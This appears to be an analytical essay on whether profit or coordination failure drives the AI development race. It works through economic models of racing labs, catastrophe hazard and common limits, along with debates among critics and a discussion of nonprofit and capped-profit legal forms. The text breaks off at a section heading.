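# Why nonprofit, state and open AI developers do not settle whether profit drives the AI race

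## The dispute, and the test that nonprofit developers seem to offer

The AI race is the contest among a small number of companies, and the governments behind some of them, to build the most capable AI first. Here, a developer is racing if it develops or releases AI faster, or with less safety work, than it would choose to if its rivals were not moving. A developer that would do the same without rivals is not racing, however fast it moves.

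People disagree about why AI developers race. Some blame profit, saying that developers hurry because their owners and investors expect returns, or because the whole economy runs on private capital. Others blame a coordination failure, in which each rival loses by slowing down alone, whatever it hopes to win, so nobody slows down. Caps on returns or public ownership should slow the race if profit is the cause, but would change little if the cause is a coordination failure. In that case, rivals need a common limit, a restriction on speed that binds all of them at once and that they can check.

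Universities, volunteer groups, state institutes and a few nonprofits build AI models without any duty to pay returns to owners, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. These developers are a much weaker test of whether profit drives the AI race than they seem to be, even though it is natural to infer that if they race too, profit cannot be the reason.

### Two ways to blame profit

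The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, wrote that "profit-maximizing actors will continue barreling forward" while everyone else bears the risk. A developer at a leading laboratory told him that the people in charge mostly expect AI to make money obsolete, so for them profit is chiefly a means of raising funds. In Lovely's account, the investors who supply those funds then push for profit in earnest. The profit explanation can therefore hold at the level of the firm even if the founders aren't greedy, as long as someone with a claim on the returns can pressure the people who set the schedule.

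Google's chatbot Bard is the clearest case in the article. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red", revised how much risk it would accept and released Bard over the objections of staff, some of whom had called it a pathological liar. This looks like a company racing to protect its business. But Google was also responding to a rival, which the other camp would expect anyone to do.

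The system-level version holds that an economy run on private capital makes every developer in it race, including those without owners. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, come close to this. They write that the American laboratories constantly retrain models at the largest possible scale because of market incentives, not because the technology requires it. They quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." But they stop short of the full claim, because they also describe a developer that escapes the pressure, a group of Swiss public institutions that built a model called Apertus as a public good, using public computers and properly licensed data. And although their essay is about capitalism, they make a coordination argument when they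 dismiss pledges to scale back deployment as futile, given China's success with openly released models.

Jodi Dean, a political theorist who regards AI as a form of capital, is a similar case. She argues that billions of people produced the training data and a few appropriate it. She remarks, with some sarcasm, that those few predict enormous disruption yet "have no choice but to continue to develop as fast as they can". Read literally, her remark is the coordination-failure explanation. Lovely has since written a book, *Obsolete*, which Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes as a bird's-eye view of AI as a problem of political economy.

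Not every critic of the AI industry frames the problem as capitalism. Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel-winning economist, told Fortune (2026) that he finds "all of this discussion of capitalism so brainless". He and his co-author Simon Johnson had earlier warned that AI companies were trying to outpace each other without outside safeguards, and that unrestricted arms races tend to end badly. These views are consistent if the lack of restrictions worries him more than who owns the developers.

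### A trap with no capitalists in it

The coordination-failure explanation is older than the current race. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), who took the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander describes a multipolar trap, in which several competitors all want more of one thing, and each can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Once one does so, the rest must follow or drop out. In the end their relative positions are roughly unchanged, and everyone has lost what they gave up.

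One of his examples, with invented numbers, concerns a hundred fish farms on a shared lake. Each farm can run a filter that costs 300 dollars a month. A farm without a filter fouls the water, which costs every farm on the lake, itself included, 10 dollars a month. An owner who switches off his filter therefore saves 300 dollars and loses 10. If all hundred owners do this, each saves 300 dollars and loses 1,000.

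None of this depends on what the owners want the money for. A monastery that sold fish from the lake to feed orphans would face the same calculation.

Alexander describes ten such cases, and competitive capitalism is only one of them. The others include arms races, cancer, the spread of agriculture, and governments that cut taxes to lure business from each other. He doubts that an authoritarian state could end such contests by decree, since it would still have to compete with unconstrained societies abroad. Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that a developer's good intentions make very little difference. Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, as doubting, "in the presence of these intense competitive pressures, that intentions particularly matter." If he is right, a developer's nonprofit charter does not make much difference either.

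A critic of Alexander's essay objects that it seems to assume perfectly selfish people, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would improve the outcome a good deal. We can check this with the lake example. Suppose an owner counts a neighbour's lost dollar as five cents of his own. Switching off the filter still saves him $300, and he values the resulting loss at only about $60, so he switches it off. He would keep it running only if he counted a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. That threshold depends on how much damage falls on other people. With AI the damage might fall on everyone alive, so a small amount of concern for others could outweigh a large private gain, but only for a developer who believes in that risk.

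### The exchange under Lovely's post

Lovely announced his article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write. In the comments, Erich Grunewald disagreed with the article's line "In short, it's capitalism versus humanity". He granted that competition under capitalism is one source of the drive to build AI faster, but denied that this drive is unique to capitalism or that things would go much better under another system. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had no capitalists and still built dangerous nuclear and biological weapons. He thought the industry in China, which he ranked as probably second in AI, answered largely to the state's priorities of security, control, strategic competition and growth.

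Another commenter gave a reason to expect faster AI progress under capitalism anyway. Progress depends mainly on amassing computers, and under capitalism the owners of the computers collect the income from them. A planned economy could in principle spend a fifth of its national product on computers, but the officials deciding this might not bother, because they would gain little more from it than everyone else. The reply was that capitalism probably does speed AI up, but by too little to make the economic system a useful frame for thinking about extinction.

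Lovely's reply was milder than his article. He said the philosopher David Chalmers had made Grunewald's point to him in an interview, that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task. Lovely said he had been describing the world as it is and had made few claims about how a different system would behave. Still, he found it interesting that the leading laboratories are all corporations. He argued that a firm pursues profit, and replacing labour with AI is enormously profitable. A government also wants growth and military advantage, but it weighs them against stability and popular support, which AGI threatens. He thought governments were also more likely to pay to reduce a danger to the public, whereas a firm would leave the public to bear it.

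Grunewald refuted the claim that only capitalism produces racing, but Lovely turned out not to hold it, so the two sides were closer than the opening line suggested. The remaining question was how much extra racing the profit motive adds. The Soviet example cannot settle this, because it shows only that some racing happens without capitalists. Lovely's observation about corporations cannot settle it either, because corporations would lead the field if profit made them race harder, but also if every kind of developer raced equally hard and only corporations could raise enough money to stay ahead.

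### Perhaps there is no trap

Both camps assume that developers are moving faster than they would like. Yann LeCun, who ran AI at Meta when Lovely wrote, had a simpler view: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." On this third view, developers hurry because they think the danger is small and the benefits are large, and they would do much the same without rivals.

A commenter in another thread on the forum made the argument at more length. The people who push AI forward would die in any catastrophe along with everyone else, so they already weigh much of the public risk when they consider their own interests. The possible benefits, including longer lives and extraordinary wealth, are large enough that people would pursue them even without competitors. Some political forces, such as export controls and regulation, even slow development. On this view, the apparent trap is an ordinary disagreement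 about facts and values between the developers and their critics.

The opponent in that thread replied that the mechanism is the same as in the fish farm. A developer that takes a little more risk weighs only the danger it adds to what its rivals are already creating, but it gets the full advantage of being ahead. For a company, that advantage may be the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy, and for a state it is power. The commenter thought that most company leaders who truly expect to build AGI would like to spend a year or two on safety testing if no rivals were chasing them.

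The sceptic then agreed that competition makes AI progress faster and may lead laboratories to take more risk, but still claimed that the resulting pace is not much faster than would be best for society. This position accepts that developers are racing and denies only that the race does much harm, which is a different thesis from LeCun's.

Some evidence counts against the simple version, in which developers see no great danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2022 survey that Lovely cites, nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. But surveyed researchers do not set release dates, and an executive can believe in a 10 per cent risk and still think the benefits worth it.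 A better check, which the sceptic suggested, is whether firms lobby for rules that slow everyone, as they ought to if they would prefer a collective slowdown and race only because others do. The sceptic knew of no such lobbying. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for national and international regulation, though that is not the same as asking for a slower pace.

The third view creates a difficulty for the test with nonprofits. A nonprofit whose staff believe that AI will cure most diseases has a reason to hurry that involves neither owners nor rivals, so its speed alone does not show that it is racing.

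### The test, written out

The argument from non-commercial developers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If profit causes racing, then developers without owners to pay do not race.
2. Some developers without owners to pay do race.
3. Therefore profit does not cause racing.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is hard to establish, because that requires knowing how fast a developer would have gone had its rivals stood still. But the argument's main weakness is the word "causes" in the first premise.

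A necessary cause is one without which the effect does not happen, as fire does not happen without oxygen. If "causes" means "is necessary for", the first premise is true by definition, and the argument establishes that profit is not necessary for racing, so getting rid of shareholders would not by itself end the race. A contributory cause makes the effect likelier or larger, but other things can also bring the effect about. Smoking is a contributory cause of lung cancer, for example, but people who have never smoked also get it. If "causes" means "contributes to", the first premise is false, because nonprofits can race for other reasons even if profit contributes to the race. Lovely headed the relevant part of his article "Capitalism Makes It Worse", which is a contributory claim.

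Racing nonprofits also fail to refute the system-level version, but for a different reason. It predicts that developers without owners will race as long as they operate in an economy run on private capital, so a racing nonprofit in San Francisco supports it, if it is evidence at all. Evidence against this version would have to come from a developer outside the reach of private capital, which may be why Grunewald turned to the Soviet Union.

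The test also fails when a non-commercial developer takes its time. Schneier and Sanders offer Apertus as an example of development for the public good. Its existence does not prove that the pressure to hurry disappears without the profit motive, because Apertus does not compete with the most capable models, and a developer with no prospect of coming first gains little by hurrying, whoever owns it.

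### Too many causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has more causes than are needed to produce it. Suppose a family plans a picnic. On Saturday it rains and the car will not start, so they stay at home. On Sunday the sun is out, but the car still will not start, so they stay at home again. Sunday shows that a picnic can be cancelled without rain. It would be a mistake to conclude that rain does not cancel picnics, and the three-line argument can lead readers to make the same mistake.

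AI developers have many reasons to stay in the race, and Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes several. Researchers fear that a competitor will publish first, and they enjoy solving what the physicist Robert Oppenheimer called a "technically sweet" problem. Employees like the pay. One senior employee at a start-up put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 per cent, but said that in the meantime he got a nice house and car. Companies want revenue, American states loosen their rules to attract technology firms, and national politicians do not want to lose to China. Turning a company into a nonprofit removes the revenue motive and perhaps weakens the pay motive, but it leaves the others in place.

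Racing is also a matter of degree. Suppose a developer would spend 24 months on a new model if its rivals were standing still. If its rivals are moving, it takes 18 months without investors and 12 with them. An observer who looks only at the developer without investors sees racing cut six months from the schedule and correctly concludes that racing happens without profit. But the observer has to compare the two developers to see that profit cuts another six months.

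### What can spoil the comparison

Three well-known kinds of distortion make it hard to take the obvious next step, which is to compare non-commercial developers with commercial ones to see which hurry more.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both of the things being compared. For example, fires that draw more fire engines do more damage, because the size of the fire affects both. Among AI developers, the founders' beliefs could be a confounder. People who expect overwhelmingly powerful AI within a few years have an unusual reason both to avoid ordinary shareholders and to hurry. A nonprofit they start may be as fast as a company because of those beliefs, whatever effect shareholders have on speed.

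Selection bias arises when something connected with the outcome has already filtered the cases being studied. A survey of running club members about whether running hurts the knees would miss the people who quit because their knees gave out. A list of today's leading AI laboratories has a similar gap, since it leaves out every organisation that moved too slowly to lead.

The third distortion, interference, occurs when one organisation's situation affects the behaviour of the organisation it is compared with. Suppose two bakeries on the same street both open at seven. An investor who wants higher returns buys one and has it open at five. The other belongs to a charity that doesn't seek returns, but it starts losing customers to the first, so it opens at five as well. The profit motive has made both bakeries open earlier, but a visitor who compares them finds identical hours and concludes that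 it has no effect on when bakeries open.

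## What each explanation predicts

The two bakeries opened early because of profit and rivalry together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents a model in which we can remove either profit or rivalry to see what each contributes. The model describes commercial AI laboratories, but it applies to a nonprofit with very little change.

### What a lab gains from a month

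The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner, but leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to control the dangerous later models before they arrive. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π, the profits of commercial leadership. A lab that reaches the end of the period early has a better chance of winning the prize.

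Gan measures danger as a hazard, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. The value of a month, written V, is the amount by which the total hazard over the whole period falls if the labs take one month longer. When V is 1 per cent, an extra month raises the chance of getting through safely by about a hundredth of its previous level. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

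V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols on the right have these meanings, with the values that Gan gave them:

- N is the number of labs, which is 3.
- r is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth for each month it comes later. Gan set it at 0.25 per cent.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start helps. At 0.075 per month, a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.
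- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to own at the end, Π/(Π + NB). Gan set it at one half, which makes the prize worth three times each lab's own business.

Suppose the three labs are level, and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. On average it expects to end up with 2B, made up of B from its own business and a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 3B. Getting its payoff a month sooner would be worth 0.25 per cent of that. Its chance of winning the prize would also rise from 33.3 per cent to about 35, which would add 2.5 per cent. In total, the lab would gain 2.75 per cent by finishing earlier.

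If the lab waited a month instead, the hazard facing all three labs would fall by a third of V, because only one of the three would have slowed down. The industry would gain three times as much as the lab, but the lab counts only its own gain, so it waits only if a third of V is at least 2.75 per cent. V must therefore be at least 8.25 per cent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

Plain discounting makes up 0.25 of the pressure to hurry. Another 0.50 is the hazard externality, which arises because a lab bears only a share of the danger its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 is the contest effect, which arises because hurrying improves a lab's chance of beating rivals.

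If a rule made all three labs wait together, their odds of winning would not change, and each lab would benefit from the full fall in hazard. The hurdle would then be 0.25 per cent a month, 33 times lower. Like the fish farmers on Alexander's lake, the labs would all be better off with a rule that none of them would follow alone.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan removed the contest effect and the hazard externality one at a time and recalculated what the labs would do.

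| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Labs choose separately, but being early wins nothing | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take nearly six years. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Abolishing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, so the contest seems to account for 91 per cent of the difference. But if we first make each lab count all the hazard it adds, the chance of catastrophe drops to 33 per cent, and abolishing the contest then removes only another 27 points, or 39 per cent of the difference. Gan reports both figures and their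 average, 65 per cent.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including better odds of beating its rivals, were three times as large.

None of these percentages is an estimate for the real AI industry. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The contest effect is therefore whatever haste discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. If real labs hurry because, like LeCun, they think the danger is small, their haste would still be included in the model's contest effect.

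The contest's share of the gap also depends a good deal on the assumed level of danger. If full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 or 20 per cent of the gap, depending on the order, and 44 per cent on average. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past the assumed 50 per cent without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff should use a higher figure than a general forecast.

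Even if the contest explains most of the gap, profit may or may not be to blame. The contest effect is the product κ(N − 1)π. The coordination-failure explanation concerns κ, how much a head start counts, and N − 1, the number of rivals. The profit explanation concerns π, how much the labs want to win. If either part is zero, so is the product, so the effect can't be divided into a share for each. Speed alone can't separate them either. As Gan points out, only κ times π can be inferred from the labs' research share, so the same speed fits a modest prize in a race where a head start is decisive or a huge prize in a race where it hardly helps.

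### A prize that is not money

The prize in Gan's derivation is commercial, but the derivation would also work for a developer that wants a place in history or wants to be the one that steers the technology. If such a developer starts level with its rivals, the same formula gives its hurdle, with π measuring how much it values winning relative to what it would have anyway. A nonprofit that wants to win as much as a company does has the same hurdle, 8.3 per cent.

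Gan doesn't discuss a developer that cares less about winning, but we can work out its hurdle. If winning makes up half as large a share of what it values, π falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The contest effect is then 0.075 × 2 × 0.25, or 3.75 per cent, and the hurdle is 4.5 per cent a month. (Because π is a share, halving it takes a prize worth a third as much. A prize worth half as much gives a π of one third and a hurdle of 5.75 per cent.) Racing labs stop where a month is worth 8.3 per cent, so this developer would want to slow down. Once it did, the labs would no longer be level and the simple formula would not hold. If all three labs valued winning this little, Gan's calculations put research at 8.4 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe at 49 per cent, which is much lower than 75 per cent but about eight times as high as under the common rule.

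*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents an older model that does not include money. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

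Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. If one of n teams cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

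s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 1, two teams with full enmity settle on a safety level of one half, so disaster strikes half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and there is no disaster. With five teams at that lower enmity, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

A nonprofit's mission can raise or lower its enmity, e. If its staff want safe AI to be built and do not mind who builds it, their e is near 0 and they have no reason to cut corners. If they believe that nobody else can be trusted with AI, their e is near 1 and they will cut corners as readily as any company. Staff with either view could sincerely sign the same charter about benefiting humanity.

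This also affects what a cap on returns can do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise by every firm to give part of its winnings to good causes. It finds that shrinking the payoffs of winners and losers in the same proportion changes nobody's behaviour, because only the relative gap between winning and losing matters. The promise helps because losers value the donations too. Suppose the winner gives away half, and everyone values the donated half at 60 per cent of what it would be worth to win it themselves. The effective enmity then falls to 62.5 per cent of its old level (0.5/0.8), and for two teams that start with full enmity, the chance of disaster drops from 50 to 20 per cent. But a cap that limits only what investors receive leaves power and prestige with the winner, so it does little to slow a developer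 that was racing for those.

### Can fear stop a race?

Economists have modelled whether rivals, profit-seeking or not, would slow down if the danger were great enough. They disagree, and much of the disagreement is about whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by departing from it, and the leader holds back. In between, racing and holding back are both equilibria. Two pairs of firms with the same owners, profits and danger could therefore behave differently, one racing and the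 other holding back, because they expect different things of each other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that profit makes racing inevitable.

The labs in Gan's model cannot reach such an understanding, because each chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot respond to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and respond, but pacing is harder to sustain when they can hide their progress for a while before releasing it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Real labs do keep their newest models private for a time.

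In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reached a much bleaker result, in which making a catastrophe worse does not deter players from racing. The players are already close to deploying artificial general intelligence, and each assumes that the other will deploy if it does not. A catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it, so each player expects the same harm from it whether it leads or follows. Only the prize differs, so they race for it. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

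The two results are compatible because the effect of waiting depends on what a developer's rival does. If the rival would wait too, waiting reduces the danger, so a greater danger is a stronger reason to wait. If the rival would go ahead regardless, waiting only changes which developer causes the catastrophe. A developer's decision may therefore depend more on what it believes about its rivals than on what it believes about AI.

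Countries can face the same problem without shareholders. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the advantage of coming first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, the countries tend to accelerate, though both would be better off if they slowed together. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model cannot show how strongly this dilemma affects real governments, because the researchers assumed payoffs that produce it.

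### Losses that fall on everyone else

Gan's common rule maximises what the labs expect to own. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is what critics of the profit motive care about most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product does not include all of its cost to society, and treats pressure from competitors as a further problem.

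*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) separates the effect of profit from that of competition by starting with a monopoly. The firm can release an AI system now or test it first. If the system proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and the public bears the rest. The firm's preferred timing matches society's only if two ratios are equal: the harm to the public divided by the firm's liability, and the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit. If consumers would gain twice as much as the firm, for example, the timing is right only if the public would also lose twice as much as the firm. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the public's losses from a large enough catastrophe would be hundreds of times greater than the company's, and the company would release too early even without a rival.

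That monopolist has no rivals, so it isn't racing. The profit critics can therefore be right that owners make AI development too fast, even if a coordination failure explains all of the racing. Competition doesn't always make things worse, either. When Choi and colleagues added a second firm, the two firms sometimes released too early because each wanted the advantage of going first, but sometimes each waited in the hope of learning from the other's mistakes.

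Gan's formula can also include outsiders' losses. If one lab counts those losses as well as its own, and they are nine times as large, it gives any hazard ten times as much weight. Its hurdle then falls from 8.25 per cent a month to about 0.8 per cent, even though it values the prize as much as before. By this calculation, good intentions do matter, contrary to what Hendrycks suspected.

But this lab wants to win for its own sake, whereas a mission-driven developer may believe that outsiders will do much better if it wins than if a rival does. Its concern for them then makes winning more valuable to it as well as making the danger weigh more, so the hurdle may hardly fall. If it also believes that its rivals will go ahead whatever it does, it is back in Tan's suicide region despite its good motives. So a developer that counts everyone's losses will slow down only if it believes both that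 its restraint lowers the danger and that the world does not need it to win.

### More developers, and a cautious one

All of this assumes a fixed set of rivals, but founding a nonprofit or state laboratory may add one. In Gan's model, the hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Adding the fourth lab raises every lab's research share to the highest the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent. These figures assume that three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

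*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though each expects achieving artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out of the race: "So, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

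Owners who want profit should dislike such a race and welcome a way out of it. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that companies that ask for regulation may want common rules so that they don't have to cut safety to keep up. In the forum thread about whether a trap exists, the sceptic knew of no firm lobbying for a slower pace. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. The coordination-failure explanation predicts such statements, but they are weak evidence for it, because voicing support is easy and a limit might also protect the leading companies from newcomers, as some critics warned.

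A public developer that puts safety ahead of speed might do more good than one more competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too. According to the Harris School's account, a cautious public project could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

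Gan's model is less encouraging. Rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough, with Π/B greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. If Π/B is smaller, they speed up. With three labs the threshold is 3, the value Gan assumed for Π/B, so they do neither. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the one the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

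It matters whether a cautious developer replaces a competitor or joins the competition. In Gan's model, the danger falls if one of three labs becomes cautious, but rises if a fourth lab, even a government-owned one, enters and tries to win. A university lab with no prospect of leading would hardly affect the danger in either case.

### The predictions side by side

We can use these models to state what each explanation predicts about how fast developers would go and how much safety work they would skip if one feature of the race changed and the rest stayed the same. Below, we treat each explanation as a claim about the main cause of the race, since people who think that profit and rivalry both contribute would expect something in between.

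| Change | Coordination failure | Profit, firm level | Profit, system level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rivals but keep the owners | The remaining developer slows down a great deal | It still hurries, because its owners want returns and outsiders bear most of the harm | It still hurries, because investors could put their money elsewhere |
| Remove the owners but keep the rivals | Almost no change | Developers slow down a great deal | Almost no change while private capital still supplies the money, computers and jobs |
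| Shrink the prize | Developers slow down if the gap between winning and losing narrows, whether the prize is money, power or prestige | Developers slow down as the money at stake falls | Capping one developer's returns changes little, but a cap across the economy slows everyone |
| Impose a common limit | Racing mostly stops, and developers welcome the limit | Developers keep to the limit if they must, but lobby to loosen it | The limit weakens over time, because investors gain by getting round it |
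| Add a public developer | It races if it is trying to come first | It holds back, even if its rivals do not | It races if it depends on private capital, and otherwise holds back |

Nonprofit developers seem to offer the test in the second row. A nonprofit that races is evidence only against the firm-level version of the profit explanation, and only if nobody involved in it wants financial returns.

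The first row is hard to test for a different reason. The explanations disagree about how fast the surviving developer would still go, and nobody has seen a frontier developer without rivals.

A limit shared by competing companies distinguishes the explanations better, provided that it actually restricts their speed. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not restrict speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged. If a limit did, the coordination-failure explanation predicts that companies would be glad to have their rivals bound, even if they lost something themselves. The firm-level profit explanation predicts that they would try to weaken the limit even if their rivals could not cheat.

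The system-level version is the hardest to test, because almost every developer buys from, hires from or competes with private companies. When a developer races, defenders of this version can always attribute the racing to capitalism through one of these connections. If they also count every state that competes with a capitalist country as part of the system, nothing could refute this version.

A stronger version of the profit explanation makes at least two predictions that could turn out false. One is that rivals would not race if none of them depended on private capital. A fair test would be two state programmes with public money, their own chip factories and no private competitor. If they still cut safety work to get ahead of each other, the prediction would be wrong. The Soviet weapons programmes that Grunewald mentioned don't quite meet these conditions, because their main rival was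 the United States.

The other risky prediction is that no common limit will last in an economy run on private capital. That prediction would be wrong if a limit on development speed held for ten years, with compliance confirmed by inspectors, while the companies under it kept their shareholders. A defender of the profit explanation could argue instead that private capital makes such limits harder to pass. That may well be true, but it is a claim about why governments fail to stop the race, and it is fully consistent with the coordination-failure explanation.

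## Why legal form is a poor measure of profit motive

Nonprofit law mainly restricts what an organisation may do with its surplus, and hardly limits how hard it may try to earn one. Nonprofit status is therefore a poor measure of profit motive, even though it is easy to look up and seems to identify the kind of developer that would test the firm-level profit explanation, one with rivals but no owners.

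### What a nonprofit may not do

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it may not distribute it to the people who control the organization, such as its members, directors or officers. It has to keep the money or spend it on its purposes. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, the standard account of nonprofits.

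Suppose a nonprofit laboratory has $10 million left at the end of the year. It can't pay a dividend, but it can hire researchers, buy chips, or raise its director's salary to what similar organisations pay. All of these make the laboratory larger or a better place to work, and directors of large laboratories tend to be better paid and better known than directors of small ones. A director who wants growth, pay or status therefore has a reason to seek revenue, even though nobody owns the laboratory.

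Hansmann thought the nondistribution constraint was useful where customers can't judge what they are buying. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives the example of colleges, which people may trust more if they believe a nonprofit puts education before profit. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Outsiders can't see how carefully a laboratory has tested a model, but they have some reason to trust the laboratory if nobody there can keep the money saved by testing less. Valentinov's *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint* (2006) went further, arguing that the nonprofit form removes the profit motive so that people can pursue a mission directly.

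A laboratory that tests less saves time as well as money. Nonprofit status stops the directors from keeping the money, but the laboratory still releases its AI model a month sooner. In Gan's model, nearly all the pressure to hurry came from how much a month's head start improved the odds of winning, and a nonprofit would get the same advantage.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog also questions whether Hansmann's theory explains which organisations become nonprofits. Most dental practices are for-profit, for example, even though patients know much less than their dentists do. The post puts more weight on an enterprise's purpose. If that is right, nonprofit laboratories differ from companies in their founders' beliefs as well as their legal form, and those beliefs confound comparisons between the two.

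A ban on paying out profits also matters little when a developer has none. Interfax-Ukraine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of that year and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that the company would use up another $40 billion in 2027. Investors in such a company hope to sell their shares for more than they paid, so for now they care more about growth than profit. Several mixed legal forms also have shares to sell, though a pure nonprofit does not.

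### Forms in between

In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, which limits how much its investors can earn. Its first investors could receive up to a hundred times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. Below the cap, an extra dollar of returns was worth as much to these investors as to ordinary shareholders, so the cap gave them no reason to want a slower pace. The cap would have mattered if OpenAI had become exceptionally powerful, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, describes it as a limit on investors' influence in that case.

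A public benefit corporation has ordinary shareholders, and nothing caps the profit it may pay them. Its directors must also advance a stated mission and consider other people's interests, but they decide how to balance these aims, so a board that wants to develop AI faster can argue that the mission requires it.

A charity or trust can also control a company by holding enough voting shares to choose its directors. This arrangement can confuse even specialists. CLS Blue Sky Blog lists the clothing company Patagonia among nonprofits, but Patagonia is legally a for-profit company whose shares belong to a trust and a nonprofit.

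### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

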